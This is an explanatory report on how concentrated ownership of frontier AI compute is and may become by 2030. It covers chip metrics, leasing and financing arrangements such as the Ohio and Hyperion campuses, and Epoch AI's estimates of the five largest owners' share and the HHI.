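# Concentration of Frontier AI Compute Ownership Through 2030

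## What frontier AI compute is and who the owners are

Frontier AI compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. It consists of specialized chips, and the largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of them. A few companies, mostly American, own most of the world's AI chips, and some of the best-known AI developers rent from them. The amount of hardware has been multiplying every year, so the list of owners could look quite different by 2030, though the same companies could also own an even larger share.

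### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does many simple arithmetic operations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. A laptop's processor handles a wide variety of instructions, a few at a time. An AI model needs the same few operations trillions of times, and a chip specialized for them does them much faster. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), including the H100, released in 2022, and the newer Blackwell generation. Google and Amazon also have their own AI chips, called the TPU and Trainium.

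An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, whoever designed them, and three companies make most of the fast memory in them. Rival owners therefore compete for the output of the same few factories, and most large AI companies say they want more chips than they can get.

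One chip is far too small and slow for a frontier model, so operators connect thousands of chips through a fast network into a cluster, which can work on a single job. A data center is the building or campus that houses one or more clusters, and Epoch AI's list of its other components includes networking switches, host processors, storage, cooling, power delivery, the building shell and the land. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic is the tenant, has as much computing power as roughly 700,000 H100 chips. That campus was the largest known when Epoch AI published the estimate, but its *AI chips* page now ranks SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee first. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

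Developers use clusters for training and inference. To train a model, the chips process an enormous quantity of text and other data and adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output improves. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write software. During a large training run the chips have to exchange results constantly, which is one reason developers want so many of them in one place. An inference request needs only a small group of chips, so an operator can more easily spread the work over many sites.

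The same chips can usually handle both training and inference. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, more went to R&D. Ownership estimates do not separate training chips from inference chips, and doing so would probably be difficult because companies can easily move capacity between the two uses.

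### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

Counting chips is not much use when one chip does several times the work of another. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit operations per second)

The 8-bit format is a compact, low-precision way of storing numbers that developers now widely use for training and inference. An H100 can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, a specification page from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. In Epoch AI's sales table, Nvidia's older A100 counts as about 0.3 H100e, and the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, as 0.15. With one million H100e, a developer could simultaneously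 do dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

The weakness of the H100e as a unit is that it measures only arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for every token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. Often the fetching takes longer than the arithmetic. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) works out the cost and speed of inference from four constraints: arithmetic, memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor), network bandwidth and latency. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e, even though it moves 4.8 terabytes per second to and from memory, 43% more than the H100's 3.35 (SemiAnalysis, *AI Chips for LLM Inference*).

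Li (2026), in *Inference Performance Index*, proposes a measure that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li used it in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* to find that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown almost twice as much over a year as its 8-bit arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6 times. An owner with mostly new machines therefore probably has a larger share of the world's useful inference capacity than its share in H100e suggests. The broadest estimates of ownership still use H100e.

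People in the industry more often describe a site by its electric power, in gigawatts (billions of watts). A single AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about the same as a microwave oven. SemiAnalysis puts the H100 at 700 watts alone and about 1,370 watts with its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling. At that rate, one gigawatt runs about 730,000 H100s. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of about 1.5 million average American homes, or roughly 800,000 homes per gigawatt.

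Measuring compute in gigawatts is practical for three reasons. A site's grid connection limits what the site can hold, and it stays in place when the operator replaces the chips. Outsiders can estimate power from permits and satellite images of cooling equipment, while companies seldom publish chip counts. The power drawn by a dollar's worth of chips has also stayed about the same across generations, so gigawatts are a fair guide to hardware spending.

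Power figures are a poor guide to computing capacity over time, because newer chips do more computation per watt. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, OpenAI's electrical power grew between nine and ten times, while its computing capacity, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e), grew about 17 times.

### The kinds of owner

Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle. They buy chips for their own products, and all except Meta have long run big businesses renting computing capacity to others. Google owned around a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and about half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud division.

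Frontier developers are the companies or divisions that build the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others, so ranking companies by the compute they own gives quite a different order from ranking them by the compute they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that own their chips. SpaceX fits more than one category because it took over the developer xAI, along with the Colossus data centers, and now rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, two of its competitors.

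A neocloud is a newer cloud company whose main business is renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the usual example; its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Governments also own or fund compute, commonly called sovereign compute, usually to have some capacity under their own laws. So far the amounts are small compared with those of the companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the UK, Germany and Japan, once leaders in scientific supercomputing, as marginal in AI supercomputers.

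Property and energy developers own the land, the buildings and sometimes the power plant, and lease them to whoever brings the chips. A developer can own a gigawatt site and no compute, because estimates count compute as belonging to whoever owns the chips.

### How much there is and how fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. The number of chips was also around 20 million, because weaker older chips and stronger newer ones happen to average out near one H100. If installation takes three months after the sale, about 16 million H100e were in operation at that date, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

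These figures are estimates, and for most individual chips the high end of Epoch AI's range is about twice the low end. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia publishes revenue and has disclosed some shipments. It is least confident in its figures for Amazon's Trainium, so Amazon's holdings are harder to estimate than those of a company that buys mainly from Nvidia. Some chips have no declared owner. Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

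The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months (the 90% confidence interval is 2.7 to 4.1 times a year). Epoch AI fitted this trend to the capacity sold each quarter up to late 2025, not to the accumulated stock. If sales grow at a constant rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, so using sales is reasonable over a long period.

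Sales have not grown at a constant rate, however. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared and Nvidia's H100 began to ship in volume. Since 2024 they have grown about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. The long-run figure of 3.3 includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is the better estimate of the present pace. It may be a little high, because Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches customers.

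These numbers give a rough estimate of today's stock. The stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were new that year. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would come to about 33 million and bring the total to a little over 50 million by the end of the year. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, more than the roughly 1.6 million that Epoch AI's table records for all of 2022 and 2023. For those two years, the table covers only chips designed by Nvidia and Google.

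### The forecasting question

People who worry about concentrated power care who owns frontier AI compute because the owners decide who gets to train a frontier model and on what terms. Owners can favor their own products or turn customers away, and a government that wanted to control AI development would have to pressure only a few boards of directors. Others see this concentration as normal, because many heavy industries have a few large producers whose size lowers their costs. AI compute seems to be similar. SemiAnalysis' cost model estimates that an hour of H100 time costs a hyperscaler about $1.17 and a neocloud about $1.55. If the big owners compete for customers, some of that saving should reach the people who rent.

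The question is what percentage of the world's stock of AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, the five largest owners will hold on December 31, 2030, and whether it will be higher or lower than the percentage the five largest held at the end of 2025. The five largest are whichever companies or states own the most at each date, so SpaceX could replace Oracle in the group without any change in the percentage. A forecast for today's five hyperscalers by name could point in the opposite direction.

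This question covers all AI chips, but the concern is mostly about frontier compute, the capacity in clusters big enough to train or serve the most capable models. There is no full count of who owns frontier compute. The database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page covers 86 sites and an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, so evidence about frontier clusters has to come from individual sites and contracts.

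If annual additions stopped growing and stayed at 33 million H100e from 2026 to 2030, the chips sold through the end of 2025 would make up only about a tenth of the 2030 stock, even if all of them were still running. With any further growth, the fraction would be smaller. The companies that led in 2025 will therefore keep their share only if they keep buying about as fast as the market as a whole.

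## Owning, renting, financing and controlling a cluster

Several parties could each be called the owner of a cluster. One company may own the land and buildings, another may own the chips, and a third may have the right to use both for 20 years, while lenders and guarantors stand to lose money if the project fails. A ranking of owners therefore depends on which party it counts.

### The rights in a cluster

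Google holds every right in a cluster when it fills its own data center with its own TPUs, but at many newer sites those rights are split among several companies.

| Right | Typical holder | What the holder can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Title to land and buildings | Property or energy developer, hyperscaler | Who the next tenant is, and whether to sell or mortgage the site |
| Title to chips | Cloud company, hyperscaler | Whether to move, sell, replace or pledge the chips, and who gets them when a contract ends |
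| Day-to-day operation | Cloud company, data center operator | Who has access, and when the machines are on |
| Contracted use | AI developer | Which models run, and whether the chips do training or inference, until the contract ends |
| Financial claim or risk | Lender, investor, guarantor | Very little while payments arrive; after a default, often who takes over |

Two companies often split the work of operating a cluster. One keeps the building powered and cooled, and the other runs the computers inside. Running the computers matters more for AI because it includes deciding who can log in.

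Contracted use may not let a developer choose what the chips are used for. Cloud companies host some developers' models and sell access to them. The developer earns money from the chips running its models but may be unable to switch them to research, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

Lenders' rights depend on what secures the loan. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the neocloud's filed loan agreements and finds that specific customer contracts secure all of its delayed draw term loans, which a borrower can take in stages as it buys equipment. The lenders get the first claim on the cash from each contract.

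### The Ohio campus

In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a deal for the PORTS-Pike campus in southern Ohio. SB Energy, a developer in the SoftBank group, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. The plan is for 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, and Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts.

None of the campus is running yet. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and OpenAI expects construction to last until 2032, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). A good part of the campus could therefore be operating by the end of 2030. The US government, not SB Energy, will own the adjacent gas power plant that the campus needs, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026).

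Nvidia's backstop is mainly a residual value guarantee, a promise that the finished site will be worth at least a set amount. The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* compares it to the arrangement behind a car lease. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying, and SB Energy then recovers less than the set amount from a new tenant or a buyer. For example, if a building were guaranteed at $10 billion and SB Energy could sell it for only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe about $3 billion. The actual schedule of guaranteed values is confidential.

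Nvidia (2026) disclosed in its quarterly report that its guarantee is capped at $105 billion across nine phases of construction. Hong (2026) reported in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia had earlier considered guaranteeing about $250 billion. Nvidia's exposure shrinks over each lease, and the guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

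Nvidia also gets a lot of control in return. Under the form of contract attached to the quarterly report, SB Energy has to notify Nvidia of a default before it can end the lease, and Nvidia may pay on OpenAI's behalf. If OpenAI still fails, Nvidia can choose to:

- take over the lease itself or name another company as tenant;
- have SB Energy look for a new tenant;
- have SB Energy put the site up for sale;
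- let the lease end;
- wait for up to a year while it covers certain costs.

SB Energy and OpenAI also need Nvidia's written consent to change the lease, and the site must use Nvidia hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. So if OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would have the first choice about the campus's future, even though it owns neither the land nor the buildings.

Nvidia's option to replace OpenAI as tenant may be worth less than it seems. Nvidia argues in *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* that it could find another tenant because so many customers use its hardware. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) points out that Nvidia would need this tenant just after OpenAI had failed. Demand for compute would probably be weak then, and nobody has yet had to find a new tenant for a multi-gigawatt AI campus.

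The announcements do not settle who will own the chips. Network World (2026) reported in June that OpenAI would control the computing equipment, and Nvidia expects OpenAI to build and operate the AI systems at the site, but OpenAI could do both without owning the chips. The guarantee contract allows Nvidia to enter the building to inspect, remove or sell equipment it owns there. State of AI also mentions reports of separate talks about financing up to $350 billion of chips for the campus. OpenAI could buy the chips, or lease them from Nvidia or from investors.

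Nvidia estimates that the first 4.25 gigawatts will hold about 1.5 million GPUs, worth $150 billion to $200 billion, and that the operator will replace them several times over 20 years. A current GB200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 1.5 million of them would come to 3.8 million H100e, almost a fifth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. The chips of 2028 will probably each provide more compute.

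### Meta's Hyperion joint venture

Meta is building Hyperion, a large data center campus, in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, it announced that a joint venture would own the campus (Meta, 2025). Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital hold 80% of the venture and Meta holds 20%. Meta manages the construction and the property and will lease the entire campus when it is finished, so it will decide what runs there despite its minority stake.

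The venture's costs of about $27 billion cover the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and connectivity equipment. Meta does not list servers among these costs, so it will presumably buy or lease the chips separately. Meta has since raised its planned investment in the campus to over $50 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta boosts investment in Hyperion data center campus to $50B+*).

Meta's lease on the campus runs for four years, with options to extend, while leases for data centers of this size typically last at least ten, according to Bisnow. Meta can therefore leave long before the bonds that helped pay for the campus are due, since they have maturities of about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

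To make up for this, Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta pays compensation up to a cap. The investors bear any loss above the cap, and the whole loss after the guarantee expires. Blue Owl's funds would normally lose their stake before the bondholders lost anything.

Both Hyperion and the Ohio campus have a developer or investors who own the buildings, a single tenant and a guarantee on the value of the site. The main difference is that Meta is rich enough to guarantee its own site, while OpenAI needed Nvidia's credit. In July 2026, Meta announced almost the same structure for a campus in El Paso, this time with BlackRock as the 80% investor and four options that could extend the lease to 20 years.

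### Google's fleet

Google clearly owns its chips, but several groups with different interests use them. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which 3.7 million were TPUs and 1.2 million Nvidia chips. Allowing for the time it takes to install them, about 3.4 million H100e were running.

With about half of that capacity going to Google Cloud, the other half is left for internal uses. Google DeepMind gets some of each half, because businesses buy access to its Gemini models through Google Cloud. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's part at 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

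DeepMind's share = (0.50 × 0.35) + (0.50 × 0.57) = 0.46

On these numbers, DeepMind had the use of about 1.6 million H100e. Other cloud business, such as renting chips to Anthropic, used roughly a third of the fleet, and the rest of Google, including advertising, search and maps, used a little over a fifth.

The 35% and 57% are mostly guesses, and Epoch AI's range for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%. Some evidence supports a large share. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent almost $17 billion in 2025 on an expense category that is largely shared AI research, and SemiAnalysis thinks about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind's training. But advertising may also use much of Google's compute, because Google's advertising business is about as big as Meta's, and recommendation systems for content and ads seem to take around half of Meta's compute.

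Google's management decides how to divide the internal half of its compute, and it can move chips from DeepMind to search whenever it likes. It has less freedom with chips it has promised to a cloud customer. DeepMind has no lease to enforce, so in one sense Anthropic has a firmer right to the Google chips it rents than DeepMind has to the ones it uses.

### Epoch AI's attribution rule and the alternatives

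The most detailed public estimates of who owns AI compute come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They are meant to show which companies control the world's compute, and Epoch AI assigns ownership without strict legal or financial criteria. If a developer uses a cloud company's chips, they count as the cloud company's. If a technology company shares ownership of a site with outside investors, Epoch AI may still count the compute as the technology company's, as it does for some of xAI's data centers and plans to do for Hyperion. Epoch AI also ignores loans, so chips used as collateral still count as the borrower's.

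Under this rule, Google's whole fleet counts as its own, including the chips that Anthropic uses, and Hyperion counts as Meta's. Epoch AI describes Hyperion as jointly owned, but if the joint venture holds only the buildings and Meta buys the chips, Hyperion would also count as Meta's under a strict rule based on title to the chips.

The rule does not settle whose chips the Ohio campus's would count as. SB Energy is a landlord and will not rent out computing capacity, so the clause about cloud companies does not apply to it. If OpenAI buys the chips, they are OpenAI's. If Nvidia or a group of investors keeps title to the chips and leases them to OpenAI, Epoch AI's treatment of xAI and Hyperion suggests it would still count them as OpenAI's. But if a cloud company installed the chips and rented them out, as Oracle does at other sites that OpenAI uses, they would count as the cloud company's.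 OpenAI could run the same models on the same chips in each case.

Counting compute by user rather than by owner would give very different totals. Google's would fall from 5.0 million H100e to 1.6 million, the estimate for DeepMind. OpenAI owned almost nothing at the end of 2025 but would have about 1.7 million, slightly more than DeepMind, though the two ranges overlap so much that their order is uncertain. Part of Google's drop occurs because the ownership estimates include chips awaiting installation and the user estimates do not.

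Counting compute by who owns the buildings would make Blue Owl's funds a major owner, and possibly make SB Energy one of the largest in the world by 2030. That seems wrong, since neither would decide how the chips are used. Counting by who bears the financial risk would be hard, because Nvidia's exposure in Ohio depends on whether OpenAI defaults and what the site is worth at the time, and Meta's exposure at Hyperion depends on a cap whose amount is not in the announcement.

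### Whether a long lease amounts to control

Some people would call tenants the real owners, because a company that uses a chip for most of its working life gets nearly everything a buyer would. OpenAI's Ohio lease should last through several generations of chips. Cloud contracts are shorter but still long compared with the life of a chip. Meta's deal with Google runs for six years, and its deal with Nebius, another neocloud, runs for five.

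Landlords can also be in a weak position. SB Energy has no data centers in operation and described itself in its listing prospectus as "substantially dependent on OpenAI", according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026). OpenAI is also becoming a part-owner of its landlord. In January, OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in SB Energy (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI has since received warrants, or rights to buy shares, worth $5.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors found a similar imbalance at CoreWeave, which is obliged to deliver while its customers hold the options.

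The usual reply is that a tenant has control only while things go well, and that the owner has control when the lease ends, the tenant cannot pay or there are not enough chips for everyone. This reply is stronger for some of these situations than for others.

The owner's leverage over renewals is fairly weak. At Hyperion, the tenant decides whether to extend the lease, and the owner must accept that decision. A cloud company whose customer has no such option can raise the price or give the chips to someone else when the contract ends, but few of the big contracts end before the close of 2030. Meta's agreement with CoreWeave, for example, runs to the end of 2031.

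In a default, the tenant loses control of the cluster, but the owner may not get it. Nvidia has the first choice in Ohio, and CoreWeave's lenders have a claim on its contracts. Finding out who would take control requires reading the financing agreements, but companies redact many of the important terms, including the customers' names in two of CoreWeave's recent loans and the percentages and payment formulas in Nvidia's guarantee.

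The reply is strongest when chips are in short supply. A customer with a fixed contract should keep its chips, but the owner decides who gets any uncommitted capacity, and there is a lot of it in a market growing this fast. Owners with products of their own, such as Google and Meta, can keep the new chips for themselves.

Some owners can take back capacity they have already rented out. Nvidia rents computing capacity from AI cloud companies that buy its chips, under contracts that let the companies stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to customers who pay more. But Nvidia has an interest in helping them find customers, and a developer that needed the chips would probably not accept such a clause.

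On balance, tenants have most of the control over what runs on today's chips, while owners have more control over who gets the next ones. A forecast for 2030 is mostly about chips that don't exist yet, so ownership is worth tracking even if OpenAI has all the control it needs over the chips it rents now. But ownership is a poor measure of who has the most compute for training models, which requires a separate count of who uses the chips.

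### The meaning of "owns"

From here on, a company owns compute if it holds title to the chips. Owning the land or the building, lending money, or guaranteeing a lease is not enough. Rented chips belong to the company that rents them out, so SpaceX owns the capacity it rents to its rivals. Chips that a foreign company owns at a government-sponsored site count as the company's, not the state's.

The one exception is when a joint venture, leasing company or chipmaker holds title to chips only as a way of financing them, and one other company runs them for its own purposes. Those chips count as the compute of the company that runs them. Epoch AI's approach is similar, so its estimates need no adjustment.

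Google therefore owns its entire fleet, and Meta owns the compute at Hyperion. SB Energy owns no compute in Ohio. OpenAI will own the compute there if it buys the chips or leases them from Nvidia or investors. If OpenAI rents from a cloud company instead, that company will own it. Depending on the choice, the 2030 figures could include several million H100e owned by a company that owned almost no compute in 2025.

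## How concentrated ownership is now, and how to measure it

Epoch AI estimates that, by this definition, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned around a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Companies rarely disclose how many chips they buy, so these are all modeled estimates, and the total for the five companies is more reliable than the figure for any one of them.

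### The five-firm share and the HHI

The five-firm share is the percentage of the total that the five largest owners hold. The five hyperscalers appear to be the five largest owners, so their 71% is also the five-firm share. The next-largest owner is probably CoreWeave, which had about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, or a little over 4% of the world's compute.

The five-firm share does not depend on how the five divide their part. It would still be 71% if Google owned 51% of the world's compute and the other four owned 5% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does depend on the division. It is the sum of the squares of every owner's percentage share:

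HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

A single owner would give 100² = 10,000, while 100 owners with 1% each would give only 100. If Google has 25% and the other four hyperscalers share their 46% equally, with 11.5% each, the five contribute:

25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The other four differ in size, which raises the sum. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spend on Nvidia hardware in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1. If Microsoft had 17% of the world's compute, Meta 12%, Amazon 11% and Oracle 6%, the five would contribute 1,215. Everyone else together holds 29%, and if none of them is larger than CoreWeave, they can add at most about 125 (29 × 4.3). The HHI for the whole world is therefore probably between 1,200 and 1,350, close to the 1,250 that eight equal owners would give.

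Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. Ownership of AI compute, at 1,250, is well below that, but the comparison is loose because the guidelines are about companies that compete for the same customers, and much of this compute is not for rent. Meta had no cloud division when Epoch AI made its estimates, and Google uses part of its compute for its own models and products. A developer that wants to rent 100,000 connected chips probably has fewer sellers to choose from than the HHI suggests.

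The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The second and third rows of this table are invented cases:

| Case | Google | Each of the other four | Five-firm share | HHI from the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025, simplified | 25% | 11.5% | 71% | 1,154 |
| Google pulls ahead | 35% | 8% | 67% | 1,481 |
| The other four catch up | 15% | 15% | 75% | 1,125 |

If Google pulled ahead while the other four lost ground, the five-firm share would fall and the HHI would rise. The five-firm share is more useful to a government that wants to know how many companies it would have to regulate, and the HHI to someone who worries that one company will end up with most of the compute.

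### How Epoch AI estimates who owns what

Epoch AI estimates how many chips of each type suppliers have sold, mainly from the suppliers' revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among owners. This is easy for some types. Through 2025, Epoch AI attributes every TPU to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon, and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group.

Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among owners because Nvidia has many customers and seldom names them. But for most of 2025, it told investors that large cloud companies accounted for about 50% of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Adding Meta brings the share to nearly 60%.

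Epoch AI splits this total among the five using estimates from financial analysts and researchers. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's revenue through January 2025 and Meta for 9.3%. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI averaged such estimates. It then divided the averages by 0.88 to get shares of data center revenue alone, because some of Nvidia's revenue comes from other products, such as gaming chips.

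| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% |
| Google | 8% | 9% |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% |

The changes for 2025 are Epoch AI's own adjustments. For example, it raised Meta's share from 11% to 13%. At 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital expenditure in 2025, which Epoch AI thought unlikely because Meta was rapidly increasing its spending on AI.

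A company's share of Nvidia's revenue is slightly lower than its share of the chips if it gets a discount. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for servers than neoclouds do. If d is the discount and h is the hyperscalers' share of the market, the number of chips they get per dollar, compared with a buyer paying the average price, is:

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, this comes to between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3% to 6%.

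The evidence for two other owners is more direct. Epoch AI based its estimate that SpaceX had 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025 on the capacity of the Colossus data centers. CoreWeave disclosed that it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 megawatts a year later. Epoch AI used the power each type of chip needs to work out how many CoreWeave had added. At typical rental prices, those chips would have earned CoreWeave about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

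Most of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation. The program picks a value for each uncertain input from a plausible range, calculates what each company owns, and repeats this thousands of times. Epoch AI publishes the median result as its estimate and the 5th to 95th percentiles as the range.

### How reliable the estimate is

Most of the analysts' estimates date from 2024 or early 2025, so Epoch AI had to extrapolate the split among companies for 2025, when Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity as in 2024. Epoch AI had recent disclosures from Nvidia about the total for the large buyers, so the five-firm share is more reliable than the HHI, which depends on the split.

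Even that total depends on what Nvidia meant by "large cloud service providers". If the term includes Meta, the five bought about 50% of Nvidia's data center hardware in 2025 rather than almost 60%, and the five-firm share could be up to six points lower. Epoch AI's reading, that the term excludes Meta, is probably right, because the analysts' estimates for 2024 give Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google a combined 48% before counting Oracle's purchases.

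The estimates for individual companies are weaker. Epoch AI treats Amazon and Google as equal buyers of Nvidia chips in 2025, though either could have bought fewer as it made more of its own. The estimate of Oracle's share for 2024 comes from a single firm. Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, provides one check. It had about 250,000 H100e by September 2025, around half of what the estimates imply Oracle bought from Nvidia in the first nine months of the year, which is plausible for its largest project.

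Google's share affects the HHI most. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100e. With everything else unchanged, Google would hold about 23% of the world total at the low end and 28% at the high end, which would contribute about 530 to 780 points to the HHI.

Some of the uncertainty does not affect shares. If Nvidia sold 10% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, every buyer's holdings would go up together. The ranges for two companies can therefore overlap even when it is fairly clear which one has more.

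The five firms' share rose from 63% to 71% for two main reasons. First, Google and Amazon make more of their own chips, all of which count toward the five firms' share. Google's TPUs and Amazon's chips made up about 18% of all compute sold by March 2024 and about 28% by the end of 2025, according to the sales table in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Second, the five firms' share of all other chips, mostly Nvidia's, rose from about 55% to 60%. Each change accounts for roughly half of the rise.

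Part of the rise may be an artifact of missing data. The sales table has no TPUs before late 2022 and no Amazon chips before 2024, so the early figures leave out chips that hyperscalers definitely owned. If the missing chips totaled 250,000 H100e, the five-firm share in early 2024 would have been 66%. Chips that other companies owned are missing too, so the true correction is probably smaller. The estimates also exclude the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which makes the rise look smaller, though Epoch AI believes these are far fewer than Google's and Amazon's.

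An earlier Epoch AI post put the five-firm share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's earlier and later estimates of the share differ by about four points, but both show it rising by six to eight points.

### The share of new capacity

A company's share of the stock reflects everything it has bought in the past, while its share of additions shows how much it is buying now. The two are linked by simple arithmetic. Suppose a group starts with a share s₀ of the stock, the stock grows by a factor of g, and the group buys a share a of everything added. If nobody scraps any chips, its share at the end is:

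s₁ = (s₀ + a × (g − 1)) ÷ g

Solving for a gives the group's share of additions:

a = (g × s₁ − s₀) ÷ (g − 1)

Companies do scrap some chips, but Epoch AI considers the effect negligible while the stock is growing so fast.

According to the sales table, the world had about 2.5 million H100e at the end of March 2024. It had about 20 million at the end of 2025, so the stock grew roughly eightfold:

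a = (8 × 71 − 63) ÷ 7 = 72%

The five hyperscalers therefore bought about 72% of the capacity added over those 21 months. This result barely changes if the stock grew only sixfold. It also depends little on the early share of 63%, because so little of today's stock is that old. A one-point error in the 63% changes the result by about 0.1 points, while a one-point error in the 71% changes it by 1.1 points. Under the earlier version of the estimate, in which the five's share rose from 60% to two-thirds, they bought about 68% of the added capacity.

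A group's share of the stock moves toward its share of additions. At the end of 2025, the five held 71% of the stock, almost the same as their 72% share of additions. If they keep buying 72% of new capacity, their share of the stock will level off at 72%, however fast the total grows. It will rise much further only if they buy a larger share of each year's chips than they did in 2024 and 2025.

The five largest hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue seems to have fallen recently. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's five largest cloud and hyperscale customers made up slightly over 50% of that revenue, and Nvidia said that its other customers had led the growth. Epoch AI puts the five's share at 53% for that quarter, while its figures for 2025 as a whole add up to about 59%. Nvidia makes over 60% of the world's AI compute, so a six-point drop would lower the five's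 share of all new compute by nearly four points, to about 68%. That is lower than their share of existing compute, so the five-firm share may have stopped rising by the start of 2026.

One quarter is not much evidence, and Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of its trend because the numbers were not final. Later evidence is mixed. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. More TPUs would normally mean a larger share for Google, but Anthropic has begun to buy some directly, so attributing every TPU to Google will no longer be accurate. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic will own 10% to 20% of the year's production if it receives the one gigawatt of TPUs that Broadcom has planned for 2026.

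### Ownership of the largest sites

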